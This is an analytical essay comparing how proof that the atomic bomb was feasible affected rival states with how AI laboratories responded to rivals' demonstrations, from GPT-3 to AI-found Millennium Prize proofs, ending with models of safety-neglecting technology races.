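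None of these forecasts included a second estimate for a rival that had never seen a bomb explode, so nobody estimated how much time concealment would gain. The forecasts still affected how attractive concealment looked, because an official who expected a lead of 20 years had little reason to give anything up to lengthen it, while one who expected four years had more.

### What leaked without an explosion

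Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a Soviet air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Ord, who does not name Flyorov, dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented it.

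Flyorov inferred that the Americans were trying to build a bomb when he noticed that journals had stopped publishing research on fission, but he could not tell from this whether they would succeed. His letter was only one of several warnings. Beria had received the MAUD report the previous autumn, so it is hard to say how much the letter influenced the decision to restart research that September.

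The project was also too large to hide completely. By Ord's count, about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. In May 1943 its supervising committee discussed letters in which an assistant attorney general had disclosed facts about Hanford to Washington state's congressional delegation, and decided to do nothing. The minutes, which Groves signed, also record that most of those present favoured using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. If it failed to go off, the bomb would sink in water too deep for easy salvage, and they thought the Japanese would learn less from it than the Germans would.

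The Soviet Union had a more direct source in the spy Klaus Fuchs, who watched the test of July 1945. Even without that test, he could have told Moscow how confident the designers were. Gosling writes that Niels Bohr favoured full publicity and international cooperation partly because he knew the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942.

### A second chance, in 1952

Seven years later the United States had to decide whether to demonstrate another new weapon. Its scientists were preparing to test a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining light nuclei. In September 1952 a State Department panel on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and Bush sat on, proposed postponing the test.

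The panel expected a successful test to spur Soviet work, because Moscow would learn that such a device was possible and that the Americans knew how to make one. Soviet scientists might also learn something about the device from its debris. Bush and his colleagues saw a last opportunity to negotiate a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could enforce by watching for the other's explosions. The date was also awkward, because the test was due within days of a presidential election and would commit whoever won.

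Defense Secretary Robert Lovett wanted the idea dropped at once. Opponents of a pause thought the Soviet Union would go ahead whatever the Americans did, so it would only waste the American lead. Ships and thousands of men were already in the Pacific, and if they missed the good weather they might wait for months. Truman would have preferred a date after the election but did not order a delay. The device exploded on 1 November with a force of about 10 megatons, hundreds of times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

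Historians have disagreed about what the Soviet Union learned from the fallout. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it gave Soviet physicists an essential clue to the American design. Veterans of the Soviet weapons programme denied this, and Holloway agrees with them that the Soviet Union could not yet collect and analyse such debris well enough. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered boxes of fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

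Soviet leaders did learn that a test had taken place. In a note of December 1952, later published by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, Beria wrote that the Americans had apparently carried out experiments of this type, and he told Soviet scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. They had been working on it since 1948 and tested it in August 1953, so the news can at most have hurried a project that was nearly complete. Beria may also have been alarmed by the news rather than newly convinced that such a bomb could be built. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb comparable to the American one until November 1955.

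The panel was therefore right that a test would spur Soviet efforts, but its opponents were right that the Soviet Union would have continued anyway. A postponement might have given diplomats some time, but it probably would not have delayed the first Soviet thermonuclear test by much.

### How much time secrecy could have bought

The Soviet Union is the only country where hiding the proof in 1945 might have delayed a bomb by years. Its scientists were already convinced that a bomb could be built and had German uranium for a reactor, so they would probably have had one running by 1947 or 1948 even on a modest budget. A working reactor would have given them their own proof that they could make plutonium, and Stalin might well have paid for the factories then. Secrecy would therefore have delayed the first Soviet bomb by perhaps one to three years. This is a guess, and the delay could have been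 shorter if Stalin had believed what Fuchs reported about American progress.

Keeping the proof back would hardly have delayed Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and had agreed to its use. Dalton and Cripps might have fought harder against spending money on a weapon that nobody had seen explode. France might have founded its atomic commission a year or two later, but its leaders did not decide on a bomb until the 1950s, when other countries' tests would have given them the proof anyway. Sweden and Switzerland would have appointed their committees later and still built no bomb.

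The Americans would also have needed the next country to keep the secret. Stalin tried to hide his first test in 1949. Gordin thinks Stalin feared an American attack before he had a stockpile. But the Americans detected the explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

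## AI demonstrations and how rival laboratories responded

AI companies usually advertise their successes because they need customers and investors, whereas Stalin tried to hide his first atomic test. The companies announce what a new system can do but withhold much of how they built it. Their rivals then know that it can be done but not fully how, much like other governments after Hiroshima.

In AI, a feasibility proof is a public result that rivals had doubted anyone could reach, announced without the method. Few announcements fit this definition exactly. Some companies publish most of the method. Sometimes a result surprises the public but not rival laboratories, because they already have something similar. A laboratory that matches a result a few months later may have been working on it before the announcement. To tell whether it was responding to the announcement, we need to know when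 it started, and companies rarely publish that date.

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text from a large amount of writing). It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. When users typed in a few examples of a task, such as translating a phrase, GPT-3 could often do the task without extra training. Many researchers had doubted that making a model bigger would alone produce this ability.

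OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and gave selected customers remote access. But its paper described the model's design, its size and the mix of texts it was trained on, so rivals got a good part of the method along with the proof.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, followed GPT-3 and eight models like it. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, finished a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. It published nothing about Gopher for another year, so it appeared to outsiders to have taken about a year and a half. In May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper, Meta, the owner of Facebook, completed the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. It gave the resulting model, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied for it.

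Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a feasibility effect in AI, but it is a judgement from case histories, and nobody can test what would have happened without the publicity. He also found that access to computing power was a major barrier. In a companion study, *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022), he estimated that the cost of copying GPT-3 fell considerably within two years, as chips improved and other developers published information and free software. Even so, only well-funded companies, or collaborations that included them, built models of this size. Meta used 992 of Nvidia's best chips for OPT-175B. A laboratory that was fully convinced in 2020 that such a model could be built, but could not afford the chips, had to wait, so the 23 months partly reflect the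 price of computing.

### ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3. The company did not publish the model, but it explained in outline that people had written and ranked answers to teach the model how to respond. It had described a very similar procedure in a paper earlier that year.

Google already knew that a chatbot could work before ChatGPT appeared. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in 2017, and in May 2021 it had publicly demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA. Executives had held back from releasing it partly because they thought wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. ChatGPT showed that people would tolerate wrong answers, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within two months.

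Google responded by reassigning staff as well as spending money. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and chief executive Sundar Pichai said that pooling their people and computers would speed up progress. In 2025 he said that Google had not thought its chatbot good enough to release, but would probably have released one a few months later anyway.

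Few AI demonstrations have affected a rival so clearly, but this one did so by raising the value of the prize. In terms of the earlier model, p was already near 1, and V rose sharply because the market was larger than Google had assumed and OpenAI was about to take it.

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote that month that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT affected when Anthropic released Claude, but Claude could not have begun as an imitation of ChatGPT, despite the short gap between the two releases.

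### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, is a better example. The company had trained the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On average, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI also published graphs showing that accuracy kept rising as the model trained for longer and as it spent longer on each question. The graphs were probably more useful to rivals than the scores, because they suggested that more spending would keep producing better results.

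OpenAI hid the chains of reasoning from users, apart from a few samples, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also withheld the training data and the details of the algorithm. But it disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Rivals therefore learned the general approach, much as readers of the Smyth Report learned which separation methods had succeeded.

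DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1. Alibaba followed that month and Google in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the full version, R1, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for the current version of o1.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning, but describes how to do this effectively as an open question. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through possible next steps, as chess programs do. Outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using both techniques, but neither worked well enough for DeepSeek. It succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers. The model's score on the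 AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% without any worked examples to learn from. Knowing that o1 worked did not keep DeepSeek from trying methods that failed, though it may have made the company more willing to continue afterward.

There are also reasons to doubt that o1 prompted this work. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematics. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek was therefore already pursuing the right approach, and probably moved faster because of o1.

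The follow-up was also cheap. According to a later version of the paper in *Nature*, the reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, which DeepSeek had built anyway. At that price, a company can test an idea without being very sure it will work.

In January 2025, OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected to train R1's underlying model included text from OpenAI's systems. Since OpenAI had hidden nearly all of o1's reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have trained R1 on it. That makes o1 the strongest of the earlier AI cases for the effect of showing rivals that something is feasible, even if the proof came with a large hint.

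### Two models, one test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into computer systems, and restricted who could use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed the attack, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had too.

OpenAI developed GPT-5.5 in parallel with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although on a chart of dates OpenAI seems to have caught up in about a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Planning, training and testing such a model takes many months, so OpenAI must have done nearly all the work before Anthropic's announcement. The two companies had similar chips, similar methods and the same commercial reasons to make their models good at programming, and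 hacking skill tends to come with programming skill.

If a rival's result follows a demonstration sooner than the work could have been done, that can be evidence against imitation. The time needed depends on the job, since training a new model takes months, but a company can apply a finished model to a new problem the same day.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give an infinite speed. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each.

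Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in his own time, spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. By 1 September OpenAI had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Inspired "by these rumors and by the step change in performance" of an unreleased model, the company set that model on all the remaining problems, according to its account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

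The effort began with about 100 agents, copies of the model working in parallel and exchanging messages, and grew to as many as 10,000. After roughly 50 hours, they found a singularity in the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, this result convinced OpenAI that the agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They solved it about 88 hours after the start. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

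The rumour was exaggerated. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved problems close to Navier–Stokes, but not the prize problem, let alone two prize problems. OpenAI responded to a success that nobody had yet achieved. Laboratories did the same with cold fusion, but in this case the result turned out to be possible.

It is less clear how much the rumour changed what OpenAI's researchers believed. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It can be worth spending a few million dollars on an attempt that will probably fail when success would bring a company so much prestige. The rumour also named Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so it was a threat as well as apparent proof that such a result was possible. OpenAI also had a new and much stronger model, which it would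 probably have tried on hard problems before long anyway.

Willison compares the episode with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for others to find it by setting agents to search. He suggests that news of an unpublished solution might likewise lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to publish first. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* warns that if everyone behaved like this, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish.

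OpenAI may have had more than the rumour to work from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and OpenAI's solution took the same broad approach as theirs, one that Buckmaster said "almost nobody" was working on. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, and that the proofs differed significantly. But it also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

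### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

On 8 September OpenAI published the proof and a version of it in Lean, but kept the model private. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the Clay institute's rules also accept.

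In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the technical university in Lausanne, said everyone had agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Mathematicians found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from.

For rival AI companies, the important result was that a model could find such a proof at all. The published mathematical proof contained almost nothing about how to train a model that could do so. OpenAI's announcement fits the definition of a feasibility proof better than GPT-3 or o1 did, because the company disclosed so little about its training method.

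On 6 October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and OpenAI revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

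Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Competitors would want that list too, because without it a company whose own model fails on fifty problems cannot tell whether that model is too weak or OpenAI's fails just as often. OpenAI did disclose that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, which is little enough to encourage any company with a comparable model.

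### Was the Riemann proof a response?

On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. They had begun work about a year before that announcement. Their claim is less secure because, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted a few days after the paper's release, they had yet to release a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

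The same day, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, specialists from the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. In December there was still no full human-readable account, and the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

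The two leading companies had now each solved a Millennium problem with an AI model, ten weeks apart. Some evidence suggests that the first success contributed to the second. Alpöge praised OpenAI's taste in mathematics and wrote that its earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. His timeline of the Riemann work runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's mass release, to 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies the first entry as a result that OpenAI announced that day. The attribution rests on Mowshowitz's account, but if he is right, Alpöge was building on published mathematics and not just on the knowledge that a proof could be found.

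But Alpöge had long wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis. When he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that this was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Claude had also worked on the problem at Anthropic before OpenAI's September announcement, and had produced a lesser result as a by-product. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been circulating a draft proof of more than 900 pages for months, written without AI, though he considers it far from ready. With several attempts already under way, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic's model had become good enough and Alpöge badly wanted to use it for this. OpenAI's success may have hurried him. Anthropic declined to comment, and there is no good evidence yet that any company moved money or staff because of OpenAI's mathematics.

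Forecasts are more informative because they record how much people doubted a result before they saw it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a panel of forecasters with good records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for resolving the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 by mid-November. So even after an AI model had solved one Millennium problem, most forecasters still thought the most famous one was years away. Within about a week of the Riemann result, bettors raised the chance of somebody settling P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium problems, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction. These forecasters and bettors were outsiders, though, and the people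 who set budgets at AI companies may have had quite different expectations.

A possible new case appeared in early December, when American security agencies issued a joint statement about recent advances in breaking codes. Eight large technology companies and the government urged everyone to move quickly to newer forms of encryption. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, put off a full account until the situation was clearer. If somebody has found a way to break a widely used cipher, every rival codebreaker can learn from the warning that it is possible. But it is not yet clear what anyone has shown, or whether an AI model was responsible.

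The cases compare as follows.

| Demonstration | What the developer kept back | First match | Interval | Probable effect of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The model | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Some, together with a detailed paper |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The model and the details of its training | Claude and Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 months | Large, but mainly as proof of demand |
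| o1, September 2024 | The reasoning, the data and the algorithm | DeepSeek's preview, November 2024, and R1, January 2025 | 10 weeks, and just over 4 months | Faster work on an idea DeepSeek already had |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model, from most users | GPT-5.5, by May 2026 | About a month | Almost none |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | The model | Riemann proof with Claude, November 2026 | 10 weeks | Uncertain, probably small |

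### Other ways for a result to spread

A follower can also learn from papers, people, the leader's products and suppliers they share. Each can shorten the work even if the follower never doubted that the result was possible.

Papers are the simplest case of a laboratory helping its rivals. The GPT-3 paper helped every company that built a similar model, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 showed other developers which techniques to use and which two had given disappointing results.

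Employees who move to a rival laboratory take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left the company and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's early progress is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could have learned from GPT-3's public success.

DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, much as it had trained R1, and the model solved 47% of the competition problems. A model of the same size trained instead by distillation, using R1's written reasoning, solved 72.6%. For a small model, then, copying a stronger model's output helped much more than knowing the technique, which helps to explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

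The influence of suppliers is harder to trace. Most leading laboratories use Nvidia's chips, so a better chip improves several laboratories' results at about the same time, even if none of them imitates another. They have also bought training data from the same contractors, who can see what each customer requests. In June 2025, when Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, one of the largest of these contractors, Google planned to stop using it, reportedly because it feared Meta would learn about Google's research. The dispute over Codex raises a similar worry about customers, whose unfinished work passes through the computers of a company that may be competing with them.

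Researchers can rule out some of these channels in particular cases. They can usually trace senior staff moves by name and date. Distillation requires the leader's outputs, so it cannot explain how a rival matches a model that no outsider could use. OpenAI's mathematics model is a promising case because the company has neither released it nor explained how it trained it. But the 722 manuscripts are model outputs, and many come with checked proofs, so a rival could train on them.

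Comparing surprising results with expected ones would also help. If proof of feasibility matters, rivals should speed up more after a result they had doubted than after one they had expected. The comparison would require records of what each laboratory believed beforehand and when it started work. Forecasting sites offer a rough substitute for the records of belief, but they don't show when work started.

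### What the measured lags include

The most widely used measure of imitation in AI is the lag of open-weight models, the time between a closed model first reaching a given test score and a downloadable model matching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

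These figures show how long a leader can expect to stay ahead, but not why the follower arrives when it does, because they don't separate what the follower learned from the leader, through any channel, from what it worked out itself. Suppose one laboratory starts a project in January and finishes in June, and another starts in March and finishes in October. The lag is four months even if the second laboratory heard nothing about the first.

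R1 came just over four months after o1, about the same as Epoch's average lag, so the timing is not evidence that o1's success gave DeepSeek a special push. The comparison is loose because Epoch's figure dates from more than a year later, and the first open-weight reasoning model may have been harder to build than later improvements.

The lag is also counted from when outsiders could first test the leader's model, and companies often finish a model well before then, as Anthropic did with Claude and DeepMind did with Gopher. The leader's technical advantage is then larger than the published lag, but the follower has also had less time since the proof became public.

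The gap between the leading companies may be close to nothing. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra drew level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of general ability in November 2026. Rivals this close will often reach the same result within weeks of each other, whether or not either announces it.

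## How far the comparison with AI holds

Copying can be much faster in AI than it was with the atomic bomb, even though fewer people are convinced by most AI announcements than were convinced by Hiroshima. After Hiroshima, a government that accepted that a bomb could be built still faced years of construction. If an AI company believes a rival's announcement, it can put its own computers to work on the same problem within days.

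Ord, who wrote his history of the bomb partly for people working on AI, lists other differences. Governments built the bomb as a weapon during a total war, whereas companies and perhaps universities may develop AI in peacetime. In 2022 he hoped that, because of these differences, AI would avoid an arms race. He offered the history as hints about dangers, not as a forecast.

### Doubt and proof

Some of the best physicists doubted that an atomic bomb could be built until they heard about Hiroshima. In AI, the doubters are more often people outside the leading laboratories, because those laboratories use similar methods and often half expect what a rival announces.

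Proof of an AI advance is usually weaker too. The destruction of Hiroshima needed little interpretation, although Heisenberg refused to believe the first report of it. A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, and whether similar questions appeared in its training data. A rival can reasonably suspect that a surprising score reflects the test more than the model's ability. It has much less reason to doubt a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, or a product it can try for itself.

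AI laboratories also see partial results long before anyone has a finished system, and a laboratory that recognises what its own results imply may not need a rival to prove that the system can be built. Ord describes a partial result that the Germans failed to use. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, they built a trial reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, so a self-sustaining reaction was within reach. Heisenberg realised after the war that this result would have justified asking for a much larger programme, but the physicists had not asked for one.

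### Factories, computers and products

Most of the money for the American bomb was spent on construction, which made up 89% of the cost of the gaseous diffusion plant, and every country that followed had to build its own plants. AI also needs expensive facilities, but the leading companies already have them and can use the same computers for different training methods from one month to the next.

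The dates of the first hydrogen bombs are weak evidence that existing facilities help a rival catch up. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the fission bomb but only one year behind with the hydrogen bomb, or three years if we count its first device comparable to the American one. Britain's lag fell from seven years to five. By then both countries had reactors, trained staff and weapons laboratories. The evidence is weak because France's lag grew from 15 years to 16, and Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had begun four years before the American test.

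Rivals also learn little from a bomb once it has exploded, but they can learn from an AI product by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. A company can prevent distillation by keeping its model private, but then it cannot sell access to it, whereas a state could benefit from bombs it kept in storage.

### Firms, states and the prize

Stalin ordered 600,000 people to work on the Soviet bomb project. A company cannot do that, and its staff can leave for a competitor. A company may also lose customers to a rival's better model, but it does not face physical destruction, so the threat signal should be weaker among firms than it was among states. That could change if governments come to see AI mainly as a military matter. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) already models the race as a series of moves by the United States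 and China. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

The first atomic bombs did not give the United States a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union. Ord cites estimates from shortly after the war that the Americans could make 16 to 18 bombs a year, or about 70 in four years. British planners thought it would take several hundred to make the Soviet Union collapse. Stalin therefore had time to build his own bomb and a reason to do so.

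Some people expect AGI to be different from the atomic bomb, because a system that can do AI research might keep widening its owner's lead. Dung (2025) replies in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If the winner did, proof that AGI is feasible would come too late to help the losers.

### Where an announcement should matter most

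In Hussain's model, spending rises with the square of a laboratory's belief that an approach will work. After a rival succeeds, a laboratory that had given the approach a 90% chance would raise its spending by about 23%, while one that had given it a 5% chance would raise its spending 400-fold, from almost nothing. Most recent AI announcements are probably closer to the 90% case, because rivals were already spending heavily on the same approach. For them, the useful news is more likely to be about the cost or the size of the market than about whether the approach works.

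The effect should be strong when somebody succeeds with an approach that most laboratories had dismissed. In the atomic case, Ord thinks the American and Soviet teams failed with centrifuges mainly because they settled on a basic design too early and then adjusted only the details. News that a centrifuge had worked would have given them a reason to start again. But rivals have to know which approach succeeded. If an AI company announces only a result, others may assume that it used the familiar method with more computers, and spend months on the wrong approach.

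The Soviet timeline doesn't directly show how much time an AI leader would have for safety work if its rivals knew its system could be built. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union took 42 months to open its last plutonium plant and almost 49 to test its bomb. Much of the research went on while workers built the plants, so we cannot simply subtract the construction time to find how long the research would have taken alone.

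In a hypothetical AI case, a rival takes one month to decide and to move its computers from other work. It then needs an average of six months to find the method and three months to train and test a model. If several rivals search independently, each with the same constant chance of success each month, the first to find the method does so in an average of six months divided by the number of rivals.

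| Follower | Calculation | Lead time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Actual dates | 49 months |
| One AI rival | 1 + 6 + 3 | 10 months |
| Five AI rivals | 1 + 6/5 + 3 | About 5 months |
| AI rival that obtains the method | 1 + 3 | 4 months |
| AI rival that obtains the method and can use a finished model | 1, plus the time to run it | A month or two |

If the necessary safety work takes a year, the leader has too little time in every AI case unless it began that work before it succeeded. The lead would be longer if the approach needed different chips or far more of them, or if rivals could not easily take computers away from paying customers. Having many rivals would also shorten the lead less if they shared the same wrong assumption. The leader can add three months to its lead by announcing three months later, provided nobody leaks the result.

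### Ord's estimate of leaks

Ord doubts that an AI laboratory could keep such a secret for long. He is answering a suggestion that developers should make AI more powerful first and work out how to control it just before it reaches strong general intelligence. He argues that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough, so rivals would be close behind and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside AI development.

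He gives no calculation for this range, but his dates for Soviet espionage roughly fit it. By those dates, Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report two months after the British finished it. Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail in October 1945, three months after its first test. Soviet intelligence learned in March 1943 that a bomb could use plutonium, about two years after American chemists isolated it and nearly three years after the Americans worked out the idea of using it in a bomb in May 1940.

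The main objection, which Ord raises, is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully. It had invested heavily in its networks and found willing recruits in communist circles, while Germany and Japan seem to have learned little. Ord replies that other convictions, such as a belief in open technology, might motivate people to leak in future. He calls this a guess, and a few leaks from one pair of allied programmes are too little evidence to settle it. An AI laboratory has far fewer people to watch than the Manhattan Project had, but its staff can resign and join a competitor.

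A leak also helps rivals only if they notice and believe it. Beria suspected that the British report was a trap. Ord points out that scientists overlooked papers on moderators and neptunium that would have helped them greatly, even though prominent journals had published them. Some safety work cannot start early because it requires testing a finished system.

However, AI does not require building factories, which strengthens Ord's conclusion. By the usual estimate, spying saved the Soviet Union only one or two years, because it still had to build its plants. An AI rival that already has the computers could use a leaked idea almost at once.

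### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than neglecting safety does.

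They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

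Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the race is most dangerous when all of them are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the next team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues state in their summary that more information increases the danger. In the last row, however, where hostility is moderate and skill matters less, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

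The model assumes that AI can be built, and the information in it is about capability. But the paper compares the case of complete ignorance to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would work. A public success that reveals the route would end some of that ignorance, which in this model makes the race more dangerous.

Luck plays no part in their race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it by letting the weaker of two states sometimes win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

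e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. They call m decisiveness. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss, and when m is very large the slightest lead wins. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win it. When both states' capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close neglect safety to get ahead. In an example graphed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with hostility at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above that. They also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, as it would if several AI companies each ran risky tests.

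They expect m to be low while researchers are still looking for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. A feasibility proof could therefore make a race more dangerous by raising m. They think this happened in the Manhattan Project, which grew enormously as doubts about the bomb faded. The project also went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller had feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The test is weak evidence of neglected safety, because, according to Ord, new calculations had convinced Teller and the others that the atmosphere could not ignite.

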